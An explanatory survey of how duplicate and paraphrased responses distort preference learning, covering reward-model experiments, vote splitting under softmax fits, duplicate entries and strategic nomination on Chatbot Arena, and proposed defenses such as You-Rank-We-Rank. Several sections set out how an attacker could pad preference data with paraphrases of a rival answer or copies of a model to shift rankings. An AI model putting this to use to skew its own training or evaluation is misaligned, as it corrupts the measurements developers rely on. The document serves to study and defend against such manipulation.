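Procaccia and colleagues present the experiment as only one instance in which clones cause problems. They note that descriptions of Paris written without a set topic might not divide so sharply into food, art and romance, and that the effect depends on the annotators. They call for research on how often clones occur and which populations make them a problem. Real datasets also contain many prompts, and annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The researchers expect similar theoretical results in that setting but do not prove them.

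### Later tests on larger reward models

No one appears to have published an experiment that added paraphrases to the training data of a full-size reward model and measured whether this changed the ranking of the other responses. The larger tests of copying, by Fleisig and colleagues and Hays and colleagues, concern leaderboards that rank whole models.

The closest test on a reward model used colours. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, as a reward model on 2,048 simulated comparisons. They then used its scores to train another copy to name a favourite colour. In the simulated population, 60% preferred blue to red. When these were the only two colours, the second copy almost always answered blue.

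The researchers then added green. The 60% now ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other 40% ranked them red, green, blue. Nobody's preference between red and blue had changed, but the trained model almost always answered red.

Everyone ranks green immediately below red, so the two are clones by Tideman's definition for elections, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues present green as an irrelevant alternative rather than a copy. Green is also a decoy for red, and the lead-change rule predicts its effect. With two colours, red's total is 0.2 below blue's. Everyone prefers red to green but only 60% prefer blue to green, so adding green raises red's total by 1 and blue's by 0.6, and red finishes 0.2 ahead. A copy that people valued exactly as much as red would not have put red ahead, because blue beats red head to head.

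This experiment covers the step that the Paris experiment leaves out. A modest change in the totals switched the model from nearly always giving one answer to nearly always giving another. In a further test, three equally large groups had cyclic preferences, so no colour deserved to win. The trained model still settled on a single colour, which happened to be green in that run. However, one-word answers are much simpler than paragraphs. Each colour appeared in well over a thousand comparisons, so the reward model did not have to recognise that different texts expressed the same idea.

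Another experiment included paraphrases in its training data but did not test padding. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from a Llama 3 model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses. For one version, they added a paraphrase of every response and gave it the original's rating. On a standard benchmark, this reward model was between 0.6 and 4.8 percentage points less accurate than one trained without paraphrases, depending on the category, but it lost less accuracy when the researchers reworded or reformatted the test items.

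A reversal like the one in the Paris experiment should not be expected here, for two reasons. First, every response received one paraphrase, so the mix of answers stayed the same. Even in a dataset of comparisons, doubling every response would double every total and leave the order unchanged. Second, Wu and colleagues trained on ratings, which give each response a target that does not depend on the other responses. Extra copies can make a network fit some responses more closely than others, but they do not change any response's win rate.

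The same work shows that reward models often treat paraphrases inconsistently. When the researchers paraphrased the test prompts and responses, the accuracy of the model trained without paraphrases fell by 5 points on ordinary chat and by 12 on safety questions. This inconsistency might not protect a reward model from padding, because the target and the rival gain or lose through their own comparisons with the added paraphrase, whether or not the network scores the paraphrase similarly to the original.

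Paraphrases for a proper test would be easy to produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to reword 400 UltraFeedback responses with as little shared wording as possible, and a second model flagged only nine of the paraphrases as possibly changing the meaning. The paper used them to evaluate reward models, not to train them. A padding test would add paraphrases of one response per prompt to the training data, have annotators compare them honestly with the other responses, and check whether the reward model's ranking of those other responses changed. The test would need prompts on which the annotators disagree.

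## Dog, cat and feline: when annotators pick one answer from a list

Instead of comparing responses two at a time, an annotator can pick the best of several, which requires reading the prompt only once. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave this reason for asking labelers to choose the best of four texts in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which describes an early OpenAI project that trained a language model on human judgements.

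When annotators pick one answer from a list, adding a copy of a response can lower its score. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with three messages, each a guess at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline".

### What the fitted formula assumes

To learn rewards from such picks, developers extend the Bradley–Terry model to lists of any length. The chance that an annotator picks response $y$ from a list $Y$ becomes

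$$P(y \mid Y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z \in Y} e^{r(z)}}$$

Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the logit model. Dividing one response's chance by another's cancels the sum, so the ratio depends only on their two rewards and stays the same whatever else is on the list. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Voting theorists use the same name for a condition on group decisions, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested that condition by adding green to a choice between red and blue.

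Under IIA, a new option takes support from all the existing ones in proportion to their shares. Suppose half of the annotators prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half of the picks. If someone adds "feline", the formula predicts a third for each message, which would require some dog-lovers to switch. In reality, dog-lovers still pick "dog", and cat-lovers divide their picks between two words that mean the same to them, which is called vote splitting in elections.

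### Sixty cat-lovers and forty dog-lovers

Now suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer cats and 40 prefer dogs.

| Messages on the list | Picks for "cat" | Picks for "feline" | Picks for "dog" | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat", "dog" | 60 | – | 40 | "cat", by ln(60/40) = 0.41 |
| "cat", "feline", "dog" | 30 | 30 | 40 | "dog", by ln(40/30) = 0.29 |

The reward now favours the minority's answer, even though every annotator reports an honest preference and nobody has changed their mind. With the rewards from the two-message list, the formula would predict 25 picks for "dog" on the longer list. The annotators make 40, so fitting their picks requires a higher reward for "dog". The new rewards imply that 57 in 100 people would choose "dog" over "cat" if shown only those two, when the true figure is 40. Collecting more picks would make this estimate more precise but would not correct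 it.

If the starting model names each animal equally often and $\beta = 5$, a model trained on the first pair of rewards answers with a cat 88% of the time, and one trained on the second pair answers "dog" 81% of the time.

### The dichotomy model

Xu and colleagues generalize the example to a "dichotomy model" with two types of people and two categories of message, such as conservative and liberal commentary. The starting language model writes the lists of messages that people choose from. People value every message in their own category equally and get nothing from the other category, so they pick at random among the listed messages that fit their type.

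Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first category, $\zeta$ the share of the starting model's messages that belong to it, and $n$ the length of each list. Xu and colleagues prove that, for lists of three or more, the trained model almost never produces the first category once there are enough data if

$$p < F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1 - \zeta)^n}$$

$F(\zeta)$ is the average share of messages that belong to the first category in lists containing both categories. A category therefore loses when its average share of the messages in these mixed lists is larger than its share of supporters. When each list has two messages, a mixed list has one from each category, so $F$ is one half and the category that most annotators support wins.

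In the simulations, 60% of people prefer the first category, and the starting model produces it 80% of the time. By the formula, $F$ is exactly 0.60 for lists of three, so the categories tie, and 0.66 for lists of four, so the majority loses. The simulated models trained on pairs almost always gave answers from the first category, while those trained on longer lists almost always gave answers from the second.

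This is the perverse incentive in the paper's subtitle. The more often the starting model produces the answers most people want, the more those answers split the same people's picks, and the lower their reward. Accidental repetition has the same effect. If a list has three river metaphors for time and one about a weaver, people who like rivers divide their picks among the three.

The model would change less completely than the proof implies. The proof's objective multiplies the reward by the number of records but keeps the penalty for drifting from the starting model fixed, so with enough data the penalty becomes negligible. If the balance between the two were fixed, the reward would still favour the wrong category, but the model would shift only partway, as in the 81% example.

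### Which training methods fail

DPO, which skips the separate reward model, fails under the same condition because it produces the same policy, as Xu and colleagues prove. Neither method fails in the dichotomy model when annotators choose between only two responses.

Two other methods fail even then. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reproduce the range of people's preferences, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) both treat a message's probability under the language model as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer any message in the first category to any in the second. Inclusive learning then makes each message in the first category 1.5 times as probable as each one in the second, however many messages each category contains. If both contain ten, the first category gets 60% of the total probability, as it should, but if the second contains 100, the first gets only 13%. Xu and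 colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

Under inclusive learning, adding redundant responses makes the idea they repeat more probable. If each pet message can have its own probability, adding "feline" to the pairwise data raises the combined probability of "cat" and "feline" from 60% to 75%.

### A test with a language model as the reward model

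Xu and colleagues also trained reward models built on a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 usually answered in one short sentence, and GPT-4 gave more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one the other 70%.

One training set had 800 lists, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. The other had 800 lists, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets. In the longer lists, however, the three GPT-4 answers split those picks, so each got about 23% on average, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

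The researchers then tested the reward models on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher and agreed with the simulated choice about 70% of the time. The model trained on lists of four tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher and agreed less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

Unlike the Paris experiment, this test used a reward model that took the text itself as input. The extra answers were new samples from GPT-4 rather than deliberate paraphrases, so the result also shows that ordinary sampling can split support. The evidence comes only from simulated annotators with two clear tastes, and results are reported for only one prompt, although Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results.

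### Copy the rival, not the target

When annotators pick one response from a list, an answer's learned reward depends on its support divided by the number of versions listed. An answer that 60% of people like best scores as if it had 30% support when it appears twice, and 20% when it appears three times. An attacker would therefore add paraphrases of the rival, as Tideman in effect did in the school election. If three of the four responses on every list are versions of the rival, a target with just over 25% support gets a higher reward than the rival.

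In pairwise data, by contrast, copying either one has the same effect on the target's lead. Decoys can help a target in pairwise data, but they have almost no effect on picks from a list because hardly anyone chooses them.

We can work through the pet example for other kinds of feedback if we assume annotators order "cat" and "feline" randomly when ranking them.

| Feedback on the three messages | How the developer fits it | Reward gap after adding "feline" |
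|---|---|---|
| Comparison of every pair | Bradley–Terry | "cat" ahead by 0.41 |
| One pick | Softmax | "dog" ahead by 0.29 |
| One pick | Split into pairs, then Bradley–Terry | "dog" ahead by 0.29 |
| Full ranking | Split into pairs, then Bradley–Terry | "cat" ahead by 0.41 |
| Full ranking | As a series of picks, each from the messages left | "cat" ahead by 0.69 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each pick into several pairwise choices might be more robust, though they warn that it could have other flaws. It does not help here, because if the chosen message counts as beating each of the others, "dog" beats "cat" 40 times and loses to it 30 times. The 30 people who picked "feline" also prefer "cat" to "dog", but their picks don't record that.

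A full ranking does record it, so splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI later did for its InstructGPT models, avoids this kind of vote splitting. Fitting the same rankings as a series of picks overcorrects. Cat-lovers put both cat words above "dog", which counts in this fit as stronger evidence for cats than a single preference between two animals.

Neither pairwise comparisons nor full rankings are safe in general. The dichotomy model has only two tastes, and a single set of rewards can match its pairwise percentages exactly. Procaccia and colleagues needed three tastes for their pairwise counterexample.

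### Whether choosers really split their support

The size and even the direction of the effect depend on whether choosers treat a paraphrase as a substitute for the original. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial AI model that reads a text and gives a probability to each option on a list. They began with the correct label and the strongest wrong label, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one.

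The correct label's average probability fell only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas IIA predicted a fall to about 0.49. The paraphrase drew mainly from the original wording's probability, but got only about a third of their combined probability instead of half. If a reward model were trained on Jev's choices, the original wording's reward would fall by about 0.37 relative to the correct label's, roughly half the drop an even split would cause.

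Other models respond very differently. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) tested Laya-421M, another model that chooses between options, and found that adding five paraphrases of a wrong option to its lists reduced its accuracy from 88% to 56%. In one example, a customer asked about a credit card's interest rate and annual fee. The paraphrases described finding a cash machine, and the original cash-machine option rose from 3% to 58%. With a judge like this, copying the target could promote it after all.

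These tests cover classification, where one option is correct, rather than people's taste in answers. They still suggest that a developer who uses an AI judge to pick from lists should check how it handles paraphrases, because an attacker could run the same check.

### Models that allow for substitutes

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, traces the objection to IIA to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960, and shows that it also applies when a language model chooses what to say. If ten paraphrases and one different answer have equal value, a softmax policy gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability. Pitis recommends the nested logit, which puts similar responses in groups and models the choice between groups, then the choice within the chosen group. If "cat" and "feline" form a group that counts as one option, the fit recovers the correct gap of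 0.41. Pitis knew of no work that had developed RLHF with this model.

Someone still has to decide which responses belong together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to learn this from annotators' choices. In its model, the values a person places on different responses can be correlated, so someone who likes one may be more likely to like another. The paper proves that pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify these correlations, even with unlimited data, but that picks from lists of three are.

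In the pet example, the pairwise percentages would be the same if "feline" were an unrelated message that happened to be as popular as "cat". When people choose from all three, 40% pick "dog" if "cat" and "feline" are synonyms, whereas IIA predicts 25%. So the list picks that mislead a softmax fit also contain evidence of duplication that pairwise data lack.

*MixDPO* (2026) relaxes IIA in preference training by using a mixed logit, which lets preferences vary between people. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) extends training to single picks and to rankings of the top few responses, but for single picks it uses the ordinary softmax formula. That version would be open to vote splitting whenever its lists contain several wordings of the same answer.

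## Identical models on a public leaderboard: gains from repeated chances

The padding described so far works because annotators disagree or split their picks between copies. When there are few votes, a copy can help even if all annotators agree, because two entries have two chances at a lucky high score. The evidence comes from public language model leaderboards, where researchers have entered the same model twice.

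### Models in the place of responses

The best-known of these leaderboards is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving one score to each language model instead of one to each response. As Fleisig and colleagues note, it rescales these scores to the range of Elo ratings, which come from chess. On that scale, a model with a 17-point lead over another should win about 52% of their contests, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%.

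A model on a leaderboard gets far more votes than a response in a preference dataset. Hays and colleagues put the usual number at thousands to tens of thousands per model, but only tens to hundreds per pair of models. The models' scores are also very close. When they wrote, the top model beat the 20th-place model only 58% of the time, a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place. A small error in a score can therefore move a model several places.

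### The same model, entered twice

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested how much luck affects leaderboard scores. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the leaderboard's operator that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 (confidence interval about 1030 to 1073) and 1069 (about 1046 to 1088). Four other models ranked between them.

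The researchers used only two copies to avoid taking up more of the visitors' time. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap could reflect a real difference in quality as well as luck, so the identical copies are a better test of luck alone.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of their work in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It gave slightly different scores for the two copies, 1054 and 1069, and pointed out that their confidence intervals overlap. The gap was therefore statistical noise.

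LMArena is right about the noise. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. But this does not answer the concern about copies, because the luckier copy still finished five places higher. With errors of this size, the higher-scoring of two identical entries lands about 6 points above the model's true level on average, and the highest of ten about 17 points above it.

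LMArena used to show each model's most optimistic rank, which counted only the rivals whose intervals lay entirely above its own. It now gives every model a unique rank by score and shows the range of plausible ranks beside it. Readers who look only at the rank see the luckier of two identical copies ahead, even though the range shows that the two may be level.

### Private tests and fresh votes

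Singh and colleagues were mainly concerned with a related practice, in which companies could test several unreleased variants on the arena and release only the one that scored best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the company could still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

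The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper gives two figures, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve, and that the width the researchers chose for the curve determined the result. When LMArena simulated identical entries with an actual Bradley–Terry fit, picking the best of 50 gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

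An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed gains from luck with gains from differences in quality between a model's variants. Helping a company find its best variant is one purpose of a leaderboard, so only the gain from luck is a bias. That gain grows very slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as votes accumulate.

LMArena's estimate is the better guide to the effect of luck because it comes from the method the leaderboard uses. However, at 3 points per place, 11 points is still worth three or four places near the top.

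New votes can correct a score inflated by luck. If a company picks the best-scoring of 50 variants, the votes behind that choice are probably too favourable, but later votes don't have this bias. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several variants before release, but it marks the score of a model tested this way as "preliminary" until enough votes have come in after the release.

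This remedy is less useful when several copies stay on the public leaderboard. Each keeps collecting votes, and at any moment one of them is the luckiest. Near-copies can also appear there without anyone attempting manipulation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Claude Opus 5 joined the text leaderboard in July 2026 as two entries with different effort settings. In September 2025, versions of the image model Seedream 4 had separate entries because different companies hosted them. Such entries may differ in quality, but each gets its own votes.

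### Why another copy usually pays

Hays and colleagues study copies that stay public. They assume that all voters share one Bradley–Terry model, so the reversals caused by disagreement cannot occur. A producer, meaning a company that submits models, wants one of its entries to rank first on the leaderboards it cares about, such as those for all models or for open-weight models. It gains nothing from how its other entries rank.

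Under these assumptions, adding a copy has two effects. The copy draws its own votes, which gives the producer another chance to finish first. This effect, which Hays and colleagues call the "lottery ticket" effect, always helps the producer. The copy is also a new opponent for every model already in the arena, which can raise or lower their scores. This "new competitor" effect can hurt the producer, but Hays and colleagues prove that it becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

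The main theorem states that a producer does better on average by submitting another copy of its model if the arena has enough models and enough votes per pair. The model must have a real chance of finishing first on leaderboards that matter to the producer. The producer must also have a real chance of winning none of them, since a company that is sure to win has nothing to gain from another copy.

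The theorem requires many votes to make the new-competitor effect small, even though the gain comes from having too few. The outcome must also remain uncertain, and as votes accumulate, it stays uncertain only for models that are nearly equal.

In the simplest example, $n$ producers each have one model, and all the models are equally good. Each producer finishes first with probability $1/n$. If one of them submits $k$ entries of its model, there are $k + n - 1$ equally good entries in all, and its chance becomes

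$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}$$

With ten producers, a second entry raises a producer's chance of winning from 10% to 18%, and ten entries raise it to 53%. A producer that could submit unlimited copies could make its victory almost certain.

This example also reveals an error in the theorem's proof, which assumes that one copy finishing above all the competing models does not make the other more likely to do so. With a single equally good competitor, each copy finishes above it half the time. If the assumption held, both copies would do so at most a quarter of the time, and the producer would win at least 75% of the time. In fact, both do so a third of the time, because bad luck for the competitor helps both copies, and the producer wins 67% of the time. Submitting the copy still helps, since one entry would win only 50% of the time. But the proof as written does not establish the general theorem, so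 its claim depends more on the simulations.

### Simulated copies on the leaderboards of January 2026

Hays and colleagues simulated votes on the largest Arena leaderboards as they stood on January 1, 2026. They treated the published scores as the models' true quality and drew votes from the Bradley–Terry model, using each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair. For each model, they then added between one and five copies, drew votes again and recorded the rank of its best entry.

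Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. Each further copy also helped, but somewhat less than the one before. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert-level prompts and multi-turn conversations, where some models rose about eight places on average. Those leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair.

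The models that gained most had scores close to those of many others, so a few extra points took them past several competitors. The best and worst models gained almost nothing, because scores are more spread out at both ends of the ranking and a model already in the top three can rise at most two places.

The votes in this test are simulated, and real voters may not follow a single Bradley–Terry model. However, treating published scores as the truth probably makes the estimated gains too small, because luck spreads those scores out and the models' true qualities are likely to be closer together. Singh and colleagues' experiment with real votes found an effect in the same direction as the simulations, but two copies of one model are too few to check its size.

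### Asking producers to rank their own entries

An operator could try to find and remove copies, but Hays and colleagues doubt this would work. The operator often can't inspect a company's model, and the company could make small changes to hide the duplication. Their alternative, You-Rank-We-Rank, does not require the operator to know which entries are copies.

Each producer submits a ranking of its own entries. The operator fits the scores as usual, then lowers any entry that scores higher than one its producer placed above it. An entry's final score is the lowest among its own score and the scores of all the entries placed above it:

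$$\text{final score of } j = \min\{\text{fitted scores of } j \text{ and of the entries ranked above } j\}$$

The two Aya-Vision copies show why this removes the advantage. Their producer must choose which to place first before it knows which will score higher. If it places the copy that scores 1069 first, its best final score is 1069. If it places the other first, that copy scores 1052 and the cap lowers the second copy's score to 1052 as well. Because the copies are identical, both outcomes are equally likely, so the best final score averages 1060.5, the same as if the producer had submitted only one copy.

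| Rule | Best score if the luckier copy is placed first | Best score if it is placed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 1069 | 1069 | 1069 |
| You-Rank-We-Rank | 1069 | 1052 | 1060.5 |
| Averaging the two scores when they contradict the producer | 1069 | 1060.5 | 1064.75 |

The last row resembles a method tested at ICML, a machine-learning conference, where authors ranked their own papers and the organizers used the rankings to adjust the reviewers' scores. That method makes good use of the authors' knowledge, but averaging would leave part of the gain from copying, so the lower score has to apply in full.

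Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a producer can gain very little under their rule by doing anything other than submitting each of its models once. This result holds for any ranking the producers submit and does not depend on the faulty step in the other proof. In the simulations, the average gain from copying fell to about zero, but a few models still rose by up to two places because an extra entry changes the opponents every model faces.

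The rule can also make the leaderboard more accurate. If producers rank their models correctly, the largest error in any score cannot increase. In the simulations, the final ranking was closer to the true one on all six leaderboards, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. It was usually still closer when the producers' rankings contained errors. The benefit disappeared only when the number of swaps needed to correct those rankings was about as large as the number of models on the leaderboard.

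### When the producer's ranking is wrong

A company may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, and neither can lead the overall ranking, but the open-weight model could lead its own category. If the company ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model will drag down the open-weight one, so it would do better to place the open-weight model first. With enough votes, honest ranking becomes nearly the best strategy, but there is then also little to gain from copies.

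Hays and colleagues therefore propose applying the cap separately on each leaderboard. The closed model would not appear among the open-weight models and so could not lower their scores. The researchers prove that, under this rule, a company that submits each model once has no reason to misreport, even with few votes. The operator would have to publish a separate ranking for every category that matters, and two models could rank in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

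An honest company may also not know which of its models is better. If it places the weaker one first, the cap limits the stronger one to the weaker one's score, and more votes will not correct this. A second variant of the rule applies the cap only when the confidence intervals of two entries overlap, so the company's ranking no longer matters once the votes clearly separate two models. The intervals of the Aya-Vision copies overlap, so the cap would still apply to them, as it should. The drawback is a small chance that the intervals are wrong and the cap is not applied to two copies.

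Private testing could help companies rank their own models. A company with a few models needs far fewer votes to compare them than a full leaderboard does. The operator would have to leave those votes out of the public score, or the company could again benefit from a lucky result.

None of the variants deals with copies submitted one after another. A company could submit a copy, wait for its score, then submit another and rank it above the first. The newest copy has nothing above it to cap its score, so the company could continue until one scored high by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem open. An operator could make this strategy harder by fixing each company's ranking in advance, but companies keep releasing new models that need a place in the ranking.

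### What carries over to reward models

Repeated chances matter when each item has few votes and someone benefits from the highest-scoring copy. Preference data often meet the first condition, since a response may appear in only one comparison. The second depends on how the developer uses the scores. No published test appears to have measured such a gain in a reward model, so the rest of this argument is inferred from the leaderboard results.

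Suppose that two answers are equally good, but one appears in a single wording and the other in five. Each wording gets its own score from 20 comparisons with evenly matched opponents, so each score has a standard error of about 0.45, and the highest of the five will typically be about 0.52 too high. Suppose also that the starting model gives the two answers equally often and divides the second evenly among its wordings. If the first answer's score is accurate and the other five have typical errors, the trained model will give the second answer 78% of the time at $\beta = 5$, mostly in its highest-scoring wording.

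A person who padded the data for this reason would only need to submit many versions of the answer they wanted to promote, without knowing how annotators disagree. But because the gain comes from luck, it would be unreliable for a single prompt. It would also shrink with more comparisons, unlike the reversal in the three-answer counterexample.

A neural network would probably reduce the gain further, because a lucky vote for one paraphrase also raises the scores of the others. If the network treated two paraphrases as the same text, they would act as one response with twice as many votes, and there would be no second chance. The gain therefore depends on how differently the network scores texts with the same meaning. In the reWordBench tests, reward models often scored such texts inconsistently, so luck could still produce some gain.

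The closest parallel to a leaderboard may be best-of-$n$ selection, which happens after training. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes it, a system samples $n$ responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest reward score. Only the top score matters, as it does to a producer who wants to finish first on a leaderboard. If the samples include several wordings of one answer, that answer has several chances to receive a score that is too high.

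*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the highest of $N$ draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The highest of ten draws averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the highest of 100 about 2.5, so the first few extra draws raise the maximum the most.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general rule that when a candidate is chosen by a noisy measurement, its true lead over the average candidate equals its measured lead multiplied by the share of the measured variation that reflects real differences between candidates. That share is zero for exact copies and for equally good wordings, so the winner's measured lead is entirely error.

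Repetition can therefore prevent a better answer from being selected. Suppose 15 of 16 sampled responses are wordings of one answer, the last is a better answer, and the reward model's errors on the 16 texts are independent and of similar size. The better answer must be ahead by about 1.7 standard deviations of that error to have an even chance of selection. If the other answer appeared only once, any lead would give the better answer a more than even chance.

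The parallel with leaderboards is imperfect because a trained reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time. Scoring the winner again will not remove the errors the model has learned, whereas fresh votes correct a leaderboard. A developer would need new human comparisons or a separately trained reward model to find out whether the winning wording was good or just lucky.

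## Copies of other models: a test on 100,000 real votes

Hays and colleagues found that a company that enters its own model twice gains from luck. The company could also enter copies of a different model that loses to its own but beats the competitors ranked just above its own. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination, and they tested it on about 100,000 public LMArena votes between 55 models. The method needs no dishonest votes, whereas Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) needed hundreds to lift a model in their simulations in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*.

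### Ten copies of the most helpful model

For each target, Fleisig and colleagues tried copying every other model. They duplicated all of that model's votes under new names, up to ten times, refitted the scores and kept the choice that raised the target the most. The search took less than five minutes on one processor for all 55 targets. LMArena publishes its ranking code, so anyone with the votes could run a similar search.

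Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average best gain was 2.74. The largest gain was 15 places, for a model that rose from 19th to 4th. Models that started near it moved much less. Lower down, DBRX Instruct rose from 49th to 39th.

Adding ten copies of a model makes this dataset much larger. The average model has about 3,600 votes, so copying it ten times adds about 36,000, or more than a third of the original total. Copying Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten times would more than double the dataset, because it has about 14,000 votes. On a live leaderboard, however, the attacker would not have to cast these votes, because ordinary visitors would supply them by comparing the copies with other models.

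### How the copies change the scores

The lead-change rule from the three-answer counterexample assumes that every pair meets equally often. Real votes are less even, so the rule needs a small adjustment. Let $n_{xz}$ be the number of votes between models $x$ and $z$. Adding $k$ copies of $z$ pushes the score of $x$ up or down in proportion to

$$k\,n_{xz}\,\big[\,p(x \succ z) - \sigma(r(x) - r(z))\,\big]$$

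The bracket is the difference between how often $x$ beats $z$ and how often the current scores predict it will. A model therefore gains from copies of an opponent that it beats more often than the scores predict. If two models have nearly equal scores, their predicted win rates against the copied model are nearly equal too, so the one that does better against it gains on the other.

Suppose a target model is 10 points behind a rival, and the scores predict that each beats a third model about 55% of the time. In fact, the target beats the third model 60% of the time, and the rival beats it 50% of the time. If all three have an average number of votes, adding ten copies of the third model raises the target by about 6 points and lowers the rival by about 6, which is just enough to put the target ahead.

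In this simulation, copying a model affects the other models in the same way as giving more weight to each of its votes. The copies have identical records and are never compared with each other or the original, so the fit gives them the same score as the original. With ten copies, each vote on the original in effect counts eleven times. A real copy would collect its own votes, so a search for duplicate records would not find it.

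### How much of the gain is luck

Duplicating the votes also duplicates their random error. The average pair of models has only about 67 votes, so an observed win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, larger than the 5-point deviations in the example. By the same rough arithmetic, if voters followed a single Bradley–Terry model exactly, chance alone would add about 16 points to an average model's score under the most favourable of the 54 possible choices. That could move a model up several places where scores are close. Fresh votes on a real copy would not repeat the same random error, so the simulated gains are probably too large.

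Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Fleisig and colleagues repeated the test on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size. Win rates are noisier in smaller datasets, so gains from luck should be larger there, but the largest gain increased slightly with dataset size. This evidence is not conclusive, because they built the larger datasets by resampling the original votes, which carries over the luck in them.

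Combining nomination with strategic prompting raised targets by up to 45 places. In strategic prompting, someone asks questions in an area where the target does well and votes honestly on the answers. The researchers simulated this by choosing the target's best language and repeating existing votes in it, up to 10,000 in all. Some languages may have had as few as 20 votes to repeat, and targets with few votes in their best language tended to gain most. We would expect this pattern if luck played a large part, so the 45-place gain is weak evidence of what copying can do.

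The simulation supports the lead-change rule in one respect, by showing that real win rates differ enough from what a single scale would predict that copies of a third model can change the order of the others. It does not show how large the effect would be if the copies collected their own votes.

### Which models are easy to move

Fleisig and colleagues fitted a regression with 11 features of each model to find out why some models moved much further than others. The most important feature was the number of other models up to 50 points above the target. A small gap to the next model up also helped the target move further, as did a win rate that varied widely between opponents.

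The first two features describe how many places a given number of points moves a model. The third fits the lead-change rule, since a model with uneven results is more likely to have an opponent that it beats unexpectedly often. But luck also makes results uneven, so this feature cannot separate luck from real disagreement. The regression is only a rough guide. It explains 56% of the variation among the 55 models it was fitted to, and its typical error is nearly two places.

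Arena's main text leaderboard of November 22, 2026 listed the 5th model at 1,507 points and the 15th at 1,493, so a 14-point gain would move the 15th model up ten places (Arena, 2026).

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found similar fragility in another Arena dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 models. Adding nine well-chosen votes changed which model ranked first, even though each vote went to whichever of the two compared models already had the higher score.

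### Do existing models already shift the ranking?

Leaderboards already contain families of related models. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family at a time and checked whether the remaining models changed order. Including a family could move an outside model by up to four places in either direction. The Claude family most often had the largest effect, probably because its strongest model had more votes than any other. Some models also benefited from the presence of others in their own family. Claude 3 Sonnet ranked two places higher with the other Claude models in the data than without them.

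Removing a family also removes many votes, which could reorder the remaining models by chance. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of votes at random. This accounted for some of the movement, but the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families raised some models by more than the random removals did.

They ran the same test on single models. They found that 42% of models ranked at least one place higher when some other model was present. For 38%, one model's presence or absence gave a larger gain than any of five random removals of votes. Five trials are a weak control because, even if removing a model were no more disruptive than removing votes at random, it would beat all five up to one time in six, and each target had 54 other models that could do so. The family results are suggestive, but the 38% may include many chance effects.

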